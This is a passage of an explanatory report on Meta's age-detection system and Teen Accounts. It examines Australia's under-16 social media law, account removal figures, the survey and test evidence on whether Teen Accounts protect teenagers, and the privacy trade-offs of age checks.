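The law requires social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s who live in Australia from having accounts. In eSafety's view, it covers ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. A company that breaks the law risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about US$33 million). Children and their parents face no penalty. The law restricts only accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube videos without logging in.

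The law doesn't prescribe one method of checking age. The regulator, eSafety, summarised its guidance in a March compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Under this guidance, platforms can't rely only on the age a user gives. They should use a "waterfall" of checks, in which a doubtful result leads to a stronger check. For example, if a user passes a face check but still seems to be under 16, the platform should ask for a bank-based check or an identity document.

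Account-based estimation is one step in this waterfall. eSafety expects a platform's model to flag accounts that seem to belong to children so that the platform can check the holders' ages. Estimation alone is therefore unlikely to satisfy eSafety, although the guidance doesn't rule it out. eSafety considers all of a company's steps together, and a court would decide whether they were reasonable.

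The Australian law sets no maximum error rate, unlike Meta's settlement with US states. To prove a breach, eSafety has to show that a platform lacked appropriate systems, not just that some under-16s are on it. This is fair to companies, since no system will find every child, but it means nobody has to measure how many children a system misses.

### How Meta finds the accounts

Meta can find and remove some of these accounts without AI, such as that of a 14-year-old who gave their real birth date. Age estimation matters for finding children whose stated age is 16 or over, including those who added a few years to their age to join before they were 13.

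Meta published a statement on its compliance on 13 August 2026 and revised it on 9 November, the day it announced the worldwide expansion. According to Social Media Today, Meta said in August that it had made suspected underage accounts easier for parents and others to report, and that it had run a campaign on both apps explaining how it detects under-16s and what happens to their accounts and memories.

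In a second report on 6 December, Meta listed "proactive AI enforcement", easier reporting for parents and stronger measures to stop teenagers from registering again, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta also receives Apple's age signal in Australia.

### How many accounts Meta has removed

Meta has given three running totals since the law took effect. The first is from January. Bloomberg's *Meta Shuts 550,000 Accounts on Australia’s Kids Social Media Ban* (2026) also reports almost 40,000 accounts on Threads for that month. The table omits Threads because the later totals do.

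| Removed by | Instagram | Facebook | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 331,000 | 173,000 | 504,000 |
| 30 June 2026 | 462,000 | 294,000 | 756,000 |
| 30 November 2026 | 1,059,000 | 477,000 | 1,536,000 |

The January and June figures are from Euronext's *Meta says it has taken down 756000 Australian teen accounts*, and the November figures from GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026).

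Meta removed about 40,000 accounts a month between January and June, and about 156,000 a month from July to November. The increase could be due to better detection, a lower threshold, or more children opening new accounts after losing old ones.

If the total rose mainly because detection improved, then when Meta reported 756,000 removals in August, it had missed hundreds of thousands of other accounts that it was later able to find.

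eSafety has published totals only for all the platforms together. The companies told it that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 310,000 others by the start of March 2026. Meta's early removals, including those on Threads, amount to about 12% of the 4.7 million. The regulator is keeping each company's figures confidential while it investigates.

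### How many children kept their accounts

eSafety's first survey after the law took effect was of parents. Between 19 January and 2 February 2026 it questioned 898 parents and carers of children aged 8 to 15. Before the law, 49.7% of them had a child with an account on at least one of the ten platforms, and afterwards 31.3% did. Among parents whose child had used Instagram with their own account, 69.1% said the child still had it. The figure for Facebook was 63.6%.

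*Early days, early insights* (2026), by the regulator eSafety, compares what 803 children aged 10 to 15 said in November and December 2025 with what the same children said in March and April 2026. The table shows how many had their own account on a platform and had used that platform in the previous four weeks.

| Platform | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten | 52.4% | 42.1% |
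| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% |

The falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to result from chance in who took part, but the falls on Meta's two apps were not. About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had at least one afterwards, and 5% of all the children had gained an account after having none.

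Parents reported a larger fall than children did. The two surveys covered different ages and months, but some parents may also have wrongly believed that an account was gone. In the second survey, the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

Press reports often say that more than eight in ten under-16s were still on social media, a figure Euronext attributes to government figures and several independent studies. The equivalent in eSafety's survey of children was 81.5%, down from 85.9%. That includes children who used a platform without their own account, which the law allows, and 73.6% of the children surveyed had used YouTube. The 42.1% who still had accounts is the better figure for judging age checks.

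eSafety also asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them. They could give more than one reason:

- 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.
- 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older.
- 18.2% said a platform's age check had got their age wrong.
- 12% had got around a check in some other way, such as with make-up or someone else's ID.
- 10.9% had help from a parent.
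- 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one.
- 7.4% had used a VPN, which can hide the country a user is in.

Among the children who still had Instagram accounts, 37.7% said Instagram hadn't asked them to confirm their age, and 30.8% had a listed age of 16 or over. Children whom Meta's model misses get no message, so the model may have missed those who said they weren't asked, or Meta may not yet have assessed their accounts.

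The regulator behind these surveys also enforces the policy, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation and reviewed the report. The children may also have misreported what they did. The biggest limitation now is that Meta has made about half of its removals since the end of June, so a survey from March and April can't show how many children have Instagram accounts today. eSafety scheduled another round for November and December 2026, which should give a better idea.

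### Why removals don't measure detection

We can't tell how well Meta detects under-16s without knowing how many it missed. Suppose all 1,059,000 Instagram accounts that Meta removed belonged to under-16s. Meta would have found 91% of under-16s' accounts if another 100,000 remain, but only 51% if another million remain.

The removals also don't show how many children lost access. If the survey's 21.6% holds for Australia's roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, about 430,000 of them were using their own Instagram accounts before the law. Meta has removed more than twice that many accounts. Some children have several accounts, and some accounts had been dormant for years. eSafety wanted platforms to remove dormant accounts too, because a child who lost one account could otherwise have switched to another.

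The total also rises when Meta removes more than one account belonging to the same child. If a 13-year-old loses an account, opens another and loses that too, Meta counts two removals, even if the child then opens a third and is still on Instagram.

Early figures suggest that the number of children who leave Instagram can be much smaller than the number of accounts removed. Meta had removed 331,000 Instagram accounts by January. By March and April, the share of surveyed children with an active account had fallen by 2.3 percentage points, equivalent to about 46,000 children nationally. The survey included only 803 children, so the true fall could be considerably larger, or there could have been none. But the survey provides no evidence that hundreds of thousands of children had left Instagram.

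A fall in the number of children with accounts would only partly reflect age detection. When eSafety asked parents why their child no longer had an account, 43.6% said the platform had deactivated it, 36.3% said the child had, and 26.6% said they, the parents, had.

The totals also include an unknown number of people who were old enough. GeekRadar notes that Meta didn't publish how often its assessments were wrong. By March, eSafety had received some complaints about platforms blocking people aged 16 or over, but it saw no sign of a widespread problem. That is mildly reassuring, but eSafety reported it before Meta sped up its removals.

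### What the regulator criticised

In its March report, eSafety described several poor practices without naming the platforms responsible, so it is unclear which of them apply to Meta.

At least one platform invited users who had said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered the wrong age. The check could wrongly pass many of them. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for face checks, a child who is exactly 15 has a 34% chance of being estimated as 16 or older, and a child who is exactly 14 has a 20% chance. The platform would have done better to trust the stated age, since few 16-year-olds claim to be 14.

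Some platforms let children repeat the same check more than ten times, although good practice is no more than five attempts. Others let a child pass the same face check again after a parent had reported the account. eSafety wanted a stronger check after such a report.

Reporting a child could also be difficult. The regulator gives the example of a mother whom a platform asked for a legal letter proving she was the child's parent. On some platforms, moderators checked a reported account for signs of the user's age and took no action if they found none. This works poorly for accounts with little activity, where a parent's report may be the only evidence.

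eSafety also criticised the use of account-based estimation. Some platforms had a model but didn't use it to enforce the law, and others relied on very few clues. Some models seemed to take months to flag an account with high confidence. A child who opens an account at 15 and a half could turn 16 before such a model reaches a conclusion.

### Investigations and political pressure

On 31 March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, announced "significant concerns" about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. It was investigating all five and hoped to finish at least some investigations and decide on enforcement by mid-year.

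That took longer than planned. eSafety was still considering a lawsuit in August, when Meta published its compliance statement. The investigations remained open on 6 December, according to a Guardian report that GeekRadar cites. If eSafety finds a breach, it can publish a notice, accept a promise that a court can enforce, or ask a court for an injunction or a penalty.

Meta's higher total in December didn't satisfy the government. Communications minister Anika Wells acknowledged progress but said there were "still far too many kids on social media", as Smalley reported in *Under pressure from Australia* (2026). eSafety had already warned in March against using early removal figures to judge whether a platform was complying. The government has been considering a stronger law since June.

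### The High Court challenge

The High Court, Australia's highest court, may strike down the law. Seven judges heard two challenges to it on 3 and 4 November 2026. One came from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, and the other from Reddit, according to *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026).

Australia's constitution contains no general right to free speech, but the High Court has held that it implies a freedom to communicate about politics. A law can limit that freedom if it does so in proportion to a legitimate aim. The Digital Freedom Project argues that the ban improperly takes the freedom away from millions of young people. Reddit raised concerns about political expression and privacy, and also argued that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms.

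Government lawyers replied that the ban is necessary to protect developing brains, according to the Associated Press article *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). They called it a "modest, non-partisan and justified curb on political expression", The Straits Times reported. Children can still see public posts without an account, which may help the government's case because it gives them some access to political debate.

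The court had apparently not ruled by early December. If it strikes the law down, Meta could put Australians aged 13 to 15 in Teen Accounts, as it does with teenagers of that age elsewhere.

### Rules in the UK, the EU and Brazil

Smalley reports that dozens of countries and the European Union have introduced social media bans for minors or are working on them. Smalley's examples are British plans for under-16s, a measure in the French parliament and an EU proposal for under-13s. The main official rules on age checks in Britain, France and the EU are older than these plans. Regulators wrote those rules mostly to keep minors away from harmful material or give them safer settings, and a new ban could bring stricter rules.

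In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age assurance on services that allow pornography or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Under guidance published by the regulator, Ofcom, in January 2025, a typed birth date doesn't qualify. Ofcom's examples of methods that could qualify include facial age estimation, photo identification and estimates based on where someone has used an email address, but not estimates based on activity on a social media account.

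Ofcom's list isn't exhaustive, so Meta could try to show that account-based estimation is accurate, robust, reliable and fair enough to qualify on its own. Meta hasn't published the kind of error rates it would need to give Ofcom.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy and safety. In July 2025 the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on how to do this. They treat age verification as the appropriate method where EU or national law sets a minimum age for social media. They leave more room for age estimation where the risks are lower, or where a platform has set the minimum age itself. Under these guidelines, Meta could use account-based estimation to move a French 15-year-old into a Teen Account, but would need age verification to enforce a legal ban.

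Brazil, by contrast, lets younger teenagers keep their accounts, but a law passed in September 2025 and in force since March 2026 requires social networks to link the accounts of users up to age 16 to a parent's or guardian's. The law also forbids companies to rely on a typed birth date to keep minors away from adults-only material.

The Brazilian law doesn't specifically approve account-based age estimation as a sufficient check. Even if regulators accept it, Meta would have the same problem it has with its own permission rule for under-16s, because a model that only separates adults from teenagers can't identify which accounts need a parent's involvement.

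## Do Teen Accounts protect the teenagers placed in them?

Moving Sofía, the 15-year-old in Guadalajara, into a Teen Account helps only if the new settings make Instagram safer for her. Meta says teenagers in these accounts see less sensitive content and get less unwanted contact, but its replies to critics haven't included figures that would let outsiders check this. In 2025, outside testers found that many of Instagram's protections didn't work or were easy to get around. Meta has since changed its content settings, so some of those results may be out of date.

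### How many teenagers have the accounts and keep the settings

In April 2025 Meta counted at least 54 million teenagers in Teen Accounts, Greenberg reported in *Meta Expands Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger*. By September Meta's count was "hundreds of millions" across Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, CP24 reported. It is unclear whether a teenager who uses all three apps counts once or three times.

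Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the default restrictions. It also reported in *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally on Instagram* (2026) that nine in ten teenagers had stayed in its newer 13+ content setting since October 2025.

Neither figure is evidence of less harm, because retention could be high whether or not the protections work. Both groups needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings, and people tend to leave defaults alone. Teenagers also have no reason to switch off a setting that does nothing, such as a comment filter that lets everything through. High retention does rule out one kind of failure, in which most teenagers quickly persuade their parents to turn the settings off.

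In a survey that Ipsos (2025) conducted for Meta, 94% of American parents of teenagers called Teen Accounts helpful for parents, and 85% thought the accounts would make it easier to help their children have positive experiences. These opinions don't show whether the accounts protected their children.

### How the Béjar study tested Instagram's tools

Arturo Béjar, a former senior engineering and product leader at Meta, led a much more detailed test in 2025 with several child-safety groups and the US research centre Cybersecurity for Democracy. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports the results.

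The researchers tested 47 of the 53 items on Meta's own list of Instagram safety announcements. They left out four that weren't mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons. Many of the tools were older than Teen Accounts, but Meta had since presented them as part of the same package.

The team created test accounts for three kinds of user: a teenager with the default settings, a supervising parent, and an adult or teenage stranger trying to make contact. They tested the tools first in ordinary use, then as a teenager trying to get around them, and then as a hostile outsider. They tested the teenage accounts just after creating them and again two weeks later, and recorded the screen throughout. Béjar ran the first round in March 2025 and repeated the work with the research centre in June and July.

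A tool got a red rating if it no longer existed or testers could get around it in less than three minutes. Yellow meant it worked but had serious limitations, such as requiring the teenager to find it and switch it on. Green meant it worked as Meta described.

| Area | Tools tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
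| Time on the app | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and Teen Account enrolment | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Nine of the 30 tools rated red seemed to have disappeared from Instagram, and testers could easily get around most of the others. The tools that worked included muting notifications at night and requiring parental approval for changes to a child's settings, according to Daily Sabah.

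Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, told RTÉ that the company disagreed with the study's methodology, and that its own research and other studies showed teenagers were seeing less harmful content. Davis didn't name the other studies or give any numbers.

The method is a good way to find out whether a tool does what Meta announced. If a filter for abusive language lets through an obviously abusive message, it has failed, and a screen recording of the failure is hard to dispute. But the study gives every announcement equal weight, so a discontinued reminder to take a break counts as much as the limit on messages from adults. Its 64% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the promised protection Teen Accounts lack. A tool that a determined person can defeat in three minutes may still stop people who don't try to get around it.

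The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how often teenagers come to harm. Fairplay used the results to argue for new laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act in the US, though Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write those recommendations.

### Harmful content

All eight content tools failed Béjar's tests. Instagram recommended graphic sexual descriptions, videos of people breaking bones, and posts about self-harm and body image to the teenage test accounts, even on the strictest content setting. Slightly misspelled searches led to material that Meta had tried to block, and Instagram's search suggestions sometimes did too. Marking videos "not interested" made no clear difference. The supervising parent's account did not show that Instagram was recommending any of this.

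Smaller tests that year had similar results. 5Rights Foundation (2025), a children's digital-rights group, called Teen Accounts a step towards safety, but its test accounts still received sexualised content and risky suggestions of people to contact. In another test, five members of the youth coalition Design It For Us used Teen Accounts for two weeks, following mainstream accounts about health, fitness or dieting to see what Instagram would recommend (Accountable Tech, *Scary Feeds*). All five received sexual content and four received content about body image or disordered eating, according to Accountable Tech's *Instagram Teen Accounts Recommend Body Shaming, Hateful, and Sexual Content* (2025). Four testers recorded distressing experiences in their daily logs, the Star Tribune reported.

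Fairplay reports that the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, judged that 97% of the short videos recommended to an account posing as a 15-year-old girl were likely to be harmful. Meta objected to the "limited methodology". That is a fair criticism of the percentage, because Instagram adapts its recommendations to what each user watches, so one account can't represent teenagers in general. But the test shows that a Teen Account could be recommended mostly harmful videos.

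These tests all took place before October 2025, when Meta introduced the 13+ setting on Instagram in the US, UK, Australia and Canada. Meta had Alice, a company formerly called ActiveFence that looks for weaknesses in online safety systems, test the new setting. Meta reported in June 2026 that Alice found 68% less mature content on Teen Accounts with the default setting than on a leading competitor's accounts for teenagers, and 96% less with the stricter Limited Content setting. Alice also found some accounts that Meta's limits on interaction had missed, and videos of "car surfing", in which people ride on the outside of moving cars. Meta says it quickly fixed both problems.

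Alice's *Evaluation of Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) describes the work as a "collaborative effort with Meta". Bark, which sells software for monitoring children's phones, said this was like a restaurant paying a critic, according to Movieguide's *Is Instagram Actually Safe for Teens Now?*. Bark has a commercial interest in parents' worries, but it is right that the test covered only content filtering, not private messages or grooming. Nobody can independently check the test's comparison with a competitor, because Meta didn't say which competitor it was.

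The percentages don't show how much mature content teenagers still see. A reduction of 68% could mean 32 mature posts in every thousand instead of 100, or about three instead of ten. The comparison with a competitor's app is also the wrong one for judging a move into a Teen Account, because Sofía is coming from an adult Instagram account. Meta reported no comparison with adult accounts.

Meta's survey of parents in April 2026 is more useful because it gives a rate. Parents in four countries rated Facebook posts that Meta had recommended to teenagers there, and fewer than 2% of the posts were rated inappropriate by most parents. But a post that 40% of parents objected to isn't counted in that figure, and a teenager who scrolls past 200 posts a day could still see three that most parents would object to.

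### Unwanted contact

Meta announced in 2021 that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. In March 2025, Béjar's adult test accounts could still message these teenagers. Meta had fixed this by the second round of tests, but the researchers saw no sign that it had removed the conversations the flaw had allowed.

Teenagers could still come into contact with strangers in other ways. Instagram recommended that the teenage accounts follow adults they didn't know, including some in other countries, and an adult can message a teenager who follows them. Teenagers could also start conversations with adult strangers whose videos they had watched. Instagram encouraged the test account to turn on disappearing messages, which users can't report once they have vanished, and displayed a burst of emojis when the account turned them on.

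The risk may be greater for Sofía than for a teenager with a new account like the ones tested. She has used an adult account, so she may already follow many adults she has never met. Moving her to a Teen Account doesn't make her unfollow them, so they can still message her.

Test accounts can show how strangers could contact teenagers, but finding out how often they do requires asking teenagers. In the summer of 2025, three advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action, the Heat Initiative and Design It For Us, surveyed 800 Instagram users aged 13 to 15. Nearly 60% reported unsafe content and unwanted messages in the previous six months, according to *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It's Not Working* (Alter, 2025). Of those who had received unwanted messages, nearly 60% believed the senders were adults, and nearly 40% had heard from someone who wanted a sexual or romantic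 relationship.

Ruston (2026), in *Before You Trust Instagram’s Teen Accounts, Take This Family Quiz*, gives narrower figures from the same survey. In the previous month, 23% of respondents had received unwanted messages or contact. Half said Instagram had recommended accounts of strangers they believed to be adults, which suggests that the recommendations Béjar's test accounts received are common.

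Meta called the survey "deeply subjective" and said it reflected a misunderstanding of the safety tools. The first objection is weak, because only the person who receives a message can say whether it was unwanted. Meta's own researchers asked teenagers similar questions in 2021.

A better objection is that some of the Instagram users surveyed, who were aged 13 to 15, probably had adult birth dates on their accounts. Suppose 20% were outside Teen Accounts for this reason, and half of that group had unwanted contact. They would account for 10 of the 23 percentage points, and the rate among teenagers in Teen Accounts would be about 16%. The survey would then support both finding more of these teenagers and improving the accounts.

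In Meta's 2021 survey, 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in a given week and almost 20% had seen unwanted sexual or nude material, according to Ruston. In a 2025 survey, 17% reported unwanted sexually suggestive content. The lower 2025 figure isn't evidence that Teen Accounts worked, because the two surveys asked different questions and Instagram changed in many other ways between them.

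### Time on the app and mental health

Night-time muting worked in Béjar's tests, but most of the other tools for managing time didn't. Meta had promised prompts to close the app after ten minutes of late-night use, but the test accounts never received one. A teenager who wanted notifications only when a friend sent a message had to go through 50 switches on ten screens. Only a supervising parent, not the teenager, could set a firm time limit.

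A Meta representative said that Teen Accounts had led teenagers to spend less time on its platforms, according to WTOP's *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger* (2025). In a statement to Alter, a spokesperson mentioned only a reduction in time spent on Instagram at night. Neither said how large the reduction was. Meta could publish that figure more easily than almost any other result, because it records how long people use its apps.

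The tests and surveys described here didn't measure whether Teen Accounts improve mental health. A teenager might see fewer posts about dieting but sleep just as badly, or spend less time on Instagram while a classmate continues to bully them there. The closest evidence is from the 2025 survey, in which 79% of those who saw unwanted sexually suggestive content said it made them uncomfortable, though feeling uncomfortable is not the same as having depression or anxiety.

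In 2022 a British coroner found that harmful material on Instagram and other platforms had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, after whom the Molly Rose Foundation is named. That finding doesn't show how much a partly effective filter would help other teenagers.

### Comparing teenagers inside and outside Teen Accounts

The best evidence would come from comparing similar teenagers with and without Teen Accounts, or the same teenagers before and after they were moved into them. Neither Meta's published figures nor the outside tests described here include either comparison.

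Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Teen Experiences on Social Media* describes a similar test in which one of the group's researchers used only two accounts, one for a 13-year-old girl and one for a 23-year-old woman. Instagram showed both accounts similar sexual videos in the first 45 minutes. Two accounts are far too few to settle the question, and the test may have taken place before Teen Accounts existed.

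A simple comparison of teenagers inside and outside Teen Accounts would be misleading. Teenagers who stayed outside by giving false birth dates may take more risks or have parents who supervise them less, so they might have worse experiences whatever their settings. Comparing teenagers before and after they enter Teen Accounts could also mislead, because a 15-year-old's habits can change a lot in a year.

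Researchers could use Meta's age-estimation system to avoid both problems. Users who score just above and just below the threshold are probably very similar, but Meta moves only those above it into Teen Accounts. Researchers could survey teenagers from both groups a few months later. If those in Teen Accounts reported much less unwanted contact, the settings would be the likely reason. Meta could also have compared countries that got the system in May 2026 with those that didn't get it until November.

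Such a study should ask teenagers about their experiences instead of counting the reports they send to Meta. According to Fairplay, Meta estimates that fewer than 1% of users report harmful experiences and that only 2% of those who do get help. A fall in reports could therefore mean that teenagers were safer or that they had given up on reporting. In the 2025 survey, 56% said they hadn't reported harmful content or messages because they were used to them.

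Only Meta has the scores needed for the threshold study. The settlement's auditor's job is to check compliance, not to find out whether Teen Accounts reduce harm.

### New accounts and other apps

Teenagers whom Meta moves into Teen Accounts may turn to accounts without those restrictions. Sofía could keep the restricted account for her relatives and open another with an adult birth date for her friends. Meta would have little evidence of her age on the new account at first, and it would still count her in its enrolment figures for Teen Accounts.

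It is unclear how many teenagers do this. In a British survey by Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, almost a third of children admitted bypassing age checks, Straight Arrow News reported. In Australia, 8.5% of surveyed children who still had social media accounts had opened a new one after losing an old one. Neither figure is specific to Teen Accounts, and teenagers placed in those can still use Instagram, so they have less reason to open a new account than teenagers who have lost theirs.

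Moving to another app takes even less effort. PPC Land quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying that teenagers in the United States use around 40 apps a week. If Sofía finds Instagram dull with the 13+ setting, she probably already has another app to use. Less time on Instagram at night could mean more sleep or more TikTok. Data from Instagram alone can't show which, but a study that recorded all the activity on teenagers' phones could.

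Teenagers may also move to a different part of the same app. The American two-hour limit exempts direct messages, so a teenager who reaches it can keep using private chats, where content filters do less and contact with strangers is a greater concern.

### What experts make of extending Teen Accounts

In August 2026, the US privacy organisation EPIC wrote that Teen Accounts and Meta's parental controls had been "shown to fall short of addressing core harms". If EPIC is right, the worldwide expansion that Meta announced in November puts more teenagers into accounts that leave the main problems in place.

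The move still has some value for Sofía. In mid-2025 Béjar's team found that two of her new protections worked: muting notifications at night and blocking messages from adults she doesn't follow.

Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation and sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, argues that Meta should offer strong default limits everywhere. In a personal article, *Meta Owes the Rest of the World Its Teen Protections* (Dad, 2026), she says the US settlement disproves years of claims that such limits would break the product. In November, Meta extended its age detection, but not the American time limits, to the rest of the world, so Sofía gets only the 60-minute reminder.

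## What are the privacy objections, and would checks by phones or app stores answer them?

Privacy groups object that Meta has to analyse every user to find the teenagers, and that people it misjudges may have to hand over a face scan or an identity document. Meta would prefer Apple and Google to check each user's age once, on the phone, and pass an age range to every app. Fewer companies would then handle documents, but many more people would need an age check. A teenager with a parent's old phone could also still pass as an adult.

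### Analysing adults to find teenagers

In the earlier example of a million accounts with adult birth dates, the software had to score 950,000 adults to find 50,000 teenagers. EFF argues that such checks threaten everyone's privacy and anonymity. It adds that the US settlement gives adults no new privacy protections or additional control over their accounts in return.

The analysis also continues after a user passes the age check, because the settlement requires Meta to watch for teenagers who cheated. Meta has agreed to improve the software that compares device IDs, phone numbers and email addresses to find people with more than one account.

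One reply is that Meta already processes likes, comments and friendships to choose posts and advertisements, so estimating age requires little new information about most adults. The privacy group EPIC has long supported age checks if companies collect as little data as possible and delete it promptly, because it thinks children and adults sometimes need to be treated differently online. It welcomed the settlement's yearly outside audits.

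That reply answers the objection about extra data better than the one about the long-term effect. A company with a ten-year duty to detect teenagers has a reason to keep collecting information about what people do. A state that later tried to limit Meta's tracking of its users might weaken the detection system it had asked for.

In its first statement on the settlement, EFF (2026) also warned that users would be more exposed to data breaches and government requests for data. The attorneys general did not promise to keep the data out of their other investigations. They could already seek most of that data, since Meta held people's posts and messages before the settlement. But Meta will now have more records of how it judged each person's age.

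### Using posts and pictures for a new purpose

Sofía's aunt wrote the *quinceañera* comment to congratulate her niece, and probably didn't expect Meta to use it as evidence of Sofía's age. Privacy laws often restrict this kind of reuse. For example, a Texas law that ComplexDiscovery cites limits the personal data companies collect to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed. Meta can disclose age estimation in its privacy policy, but that won't inform users who never read it.

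Users also can't fully control the evidence of their age. A friend may mention someone's age in a caption even if that person never does. Photos can show people who don't have an Instagram account, and Meta's visual analysis, which it introduced to find under-13s, may process their images too.

Meta's assurance that the software identifies no one doesn't address the reuse of the photo. A better defence is that using people's posts to stop strangers from messaging a 15-year-old is more important than using them to choose advertisements.

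This defence depends on Meta using the age estimate only for protection. The settlement's limits on age-check data don't apply to the resulting "teen" or "adult" label, so users have little assurance about what else Meta might do with it.

### When an estimate leads to a document

Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group that opposes broad age-verification mandates, argued in March 2025 that age estimation often fails in its aim of sparing most people from showing identification. If software estimates that someone is between 15 and 19, the platform still doesn't know whether they have turned 18 and may ask for a government ID.

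Those documents can be exposed in a breach. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, said in October 2025 that attackers had breached an outside company's system, and that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The outside company had used the photos to review appeals about age. The 70,000 figure doesn't include other users whose data the attackers also reached.

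Much like Owen, the 22-year-old photographer, the people who sent those photos wanted to correct or contest a decision about their age, and had to trust their documents to a company they hadn't chosen.

Supporters of age checks reply that companies can delete documents quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta wrongly flags 1.9 million adults over a year and half of them send a document. Meta would hold about 78,000 documents at any time if it deleted each one after 30 days, but about 2,600 if it deleted each one after a day.

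Deletion is less effective if attackers stay in the system for months, because they can copy each new document as it arrives. Face checks carry a different risk, because people can't change their faces if their video selfies leak, even though the videos don't include a name or passport number.

### People who lack documents or need anonymity

CDT argues that face checks are more likely to misjudge the age of transgender and nonbinary people, people of colour, and people with disabilities that affect their appearance. Those without suitable documents may be unable to correct the mistake. Teenagers often don't have an ID of their own, and their parents may keep their passports and birth certificates.

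Other people have documents but have good reasons not to share them. A woman who has left a violent partner may not want any company to connect her name with her account. A nurse who criticises a hospital anonymously may worry that a court could order Meta to reveal who runs the account.

Meta said in 2022 that the information from its age checks wouldn't appear on users' profiles. This keeps a user's name from other users, but doesn't protect it from a breach or a court order. A face check is better for anonymity because it doesn't require a name, though Meta may already have a phone number for the account.

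Users can also refuse the check and keep the Teen Account settings, which may only slightly inconvenience an adult in Mexico who mainly messages friends.

### Teenagers' access to speech and support

Teenagers whom Meta identifies correctly can lose access to useful content too. EFF says that Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to justify removing information about abortion medication. The company has also applied its nudity rule inconsistently to posts about breast cancer and self-examination, and more harshly to gay and lesbian content than to straight content. A 16-year-old might therefore have trouble learning on Instagram how to check for a breast lump.

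These rules are older than the settlement, but states can now enforce Meta's promise to apply them to teenagers. EFF fears that an attorney general could use this power to press Meta to hide posts about sexuality or reproductive health, and that Meta has given up the free-speech defences it could have used. EFF also argues that time limits make no allowance for teenagers who use social media for research or activism, or who can only go online late because they work.

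Parental supervision creates another problem. Under the settlement, a supervising parent can see the usernames of everyone who messages the teenager and gets a notice when the teenager first communicates directly with any adult. That could help a parent spot a predator, but it could also reveal to hostile parents that their child has contacted a support group for gay teenagers.

Child-safety groups reply that leaving teenagers unprotected seriously harms them. In a brief to a federal district court in Texas, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Digital Childhood Institute wrote that traffickers had contacted children and that others had blackmailed children with sexual images, often in apps that app stores presented as safe for young teenagers. In a case about app stores, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton argued that parents should be able to "review the commercial transactions"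 companies offer their children, according to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026).

These are good reasons to stop strangers from messaging teenagers, which restricts very little of what teenagers can read or say, but weaker reasons to hide health information. The free-speech objection is therefore more convincing against content filters and time limits than against private accounts and message controls.

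Some children's advocates would rather make the apps safer than restrict access to them. 5Rights Foundation's *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* criticises the settlement for relying on access restrictions and optional features instead of changing the design that keeps people scrolling. EPIC's model law would limit the personal data that platforms can use to choose posts for all users except adults who opted in to a more personalised feed. Platforms would then need to check ages only for people who wanted that feed. They might still need to know who is a teenager for other protections, such as blocking messages from adult strangers.

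### How the methods compare

The table compares the three methods Meta uses for most age checks with the app-store signal it would like to rely on.

| Method | What it uses | Who holds the evidence | Who may have trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-based estimation | Posts, comments, friends and activity | Meta, which already has most of it | Adults whose accounts resemble teenagers', such as coaches and teachers |
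| Facial age estimation | A video selfie | Meta and Yoti, until they delete it | Adults who look young, and people who can't make the required movements |
| Identity document | A photo of the document, usually with a name and exact birth date | Meta or an outside company | People without documents, or who can't safely share them |
| App-store age signal | An age range, which the store sends to the app | Apple or Google | People who share a phone, and teenagers whose parents can't or won't help |

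Estimating age from account data requires the least new information but involves analysing the most people. Documents reveal much more, but Meta needs them from far fewer people if it estimates age first. Banning estimation could therefore make privacy worse if platforms still had to check age, because they would probably ask more users for documents.

### How an age range gets from a phone to an app

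In Australia, a parent who sets up a teenager's phone can have Apple assign the age range it passes to app developers, according to the November update to Meta's compliance statement.

Meta has also raised Instagram's and Facebook's age rating in Apple's Australian store to 16+, so it can use the signal to check whether a new user meets the legal minimum age. Meta hasn't said how many Australian teenagers have an age range on their phones, or how often the range doesn't match the age they typed in.

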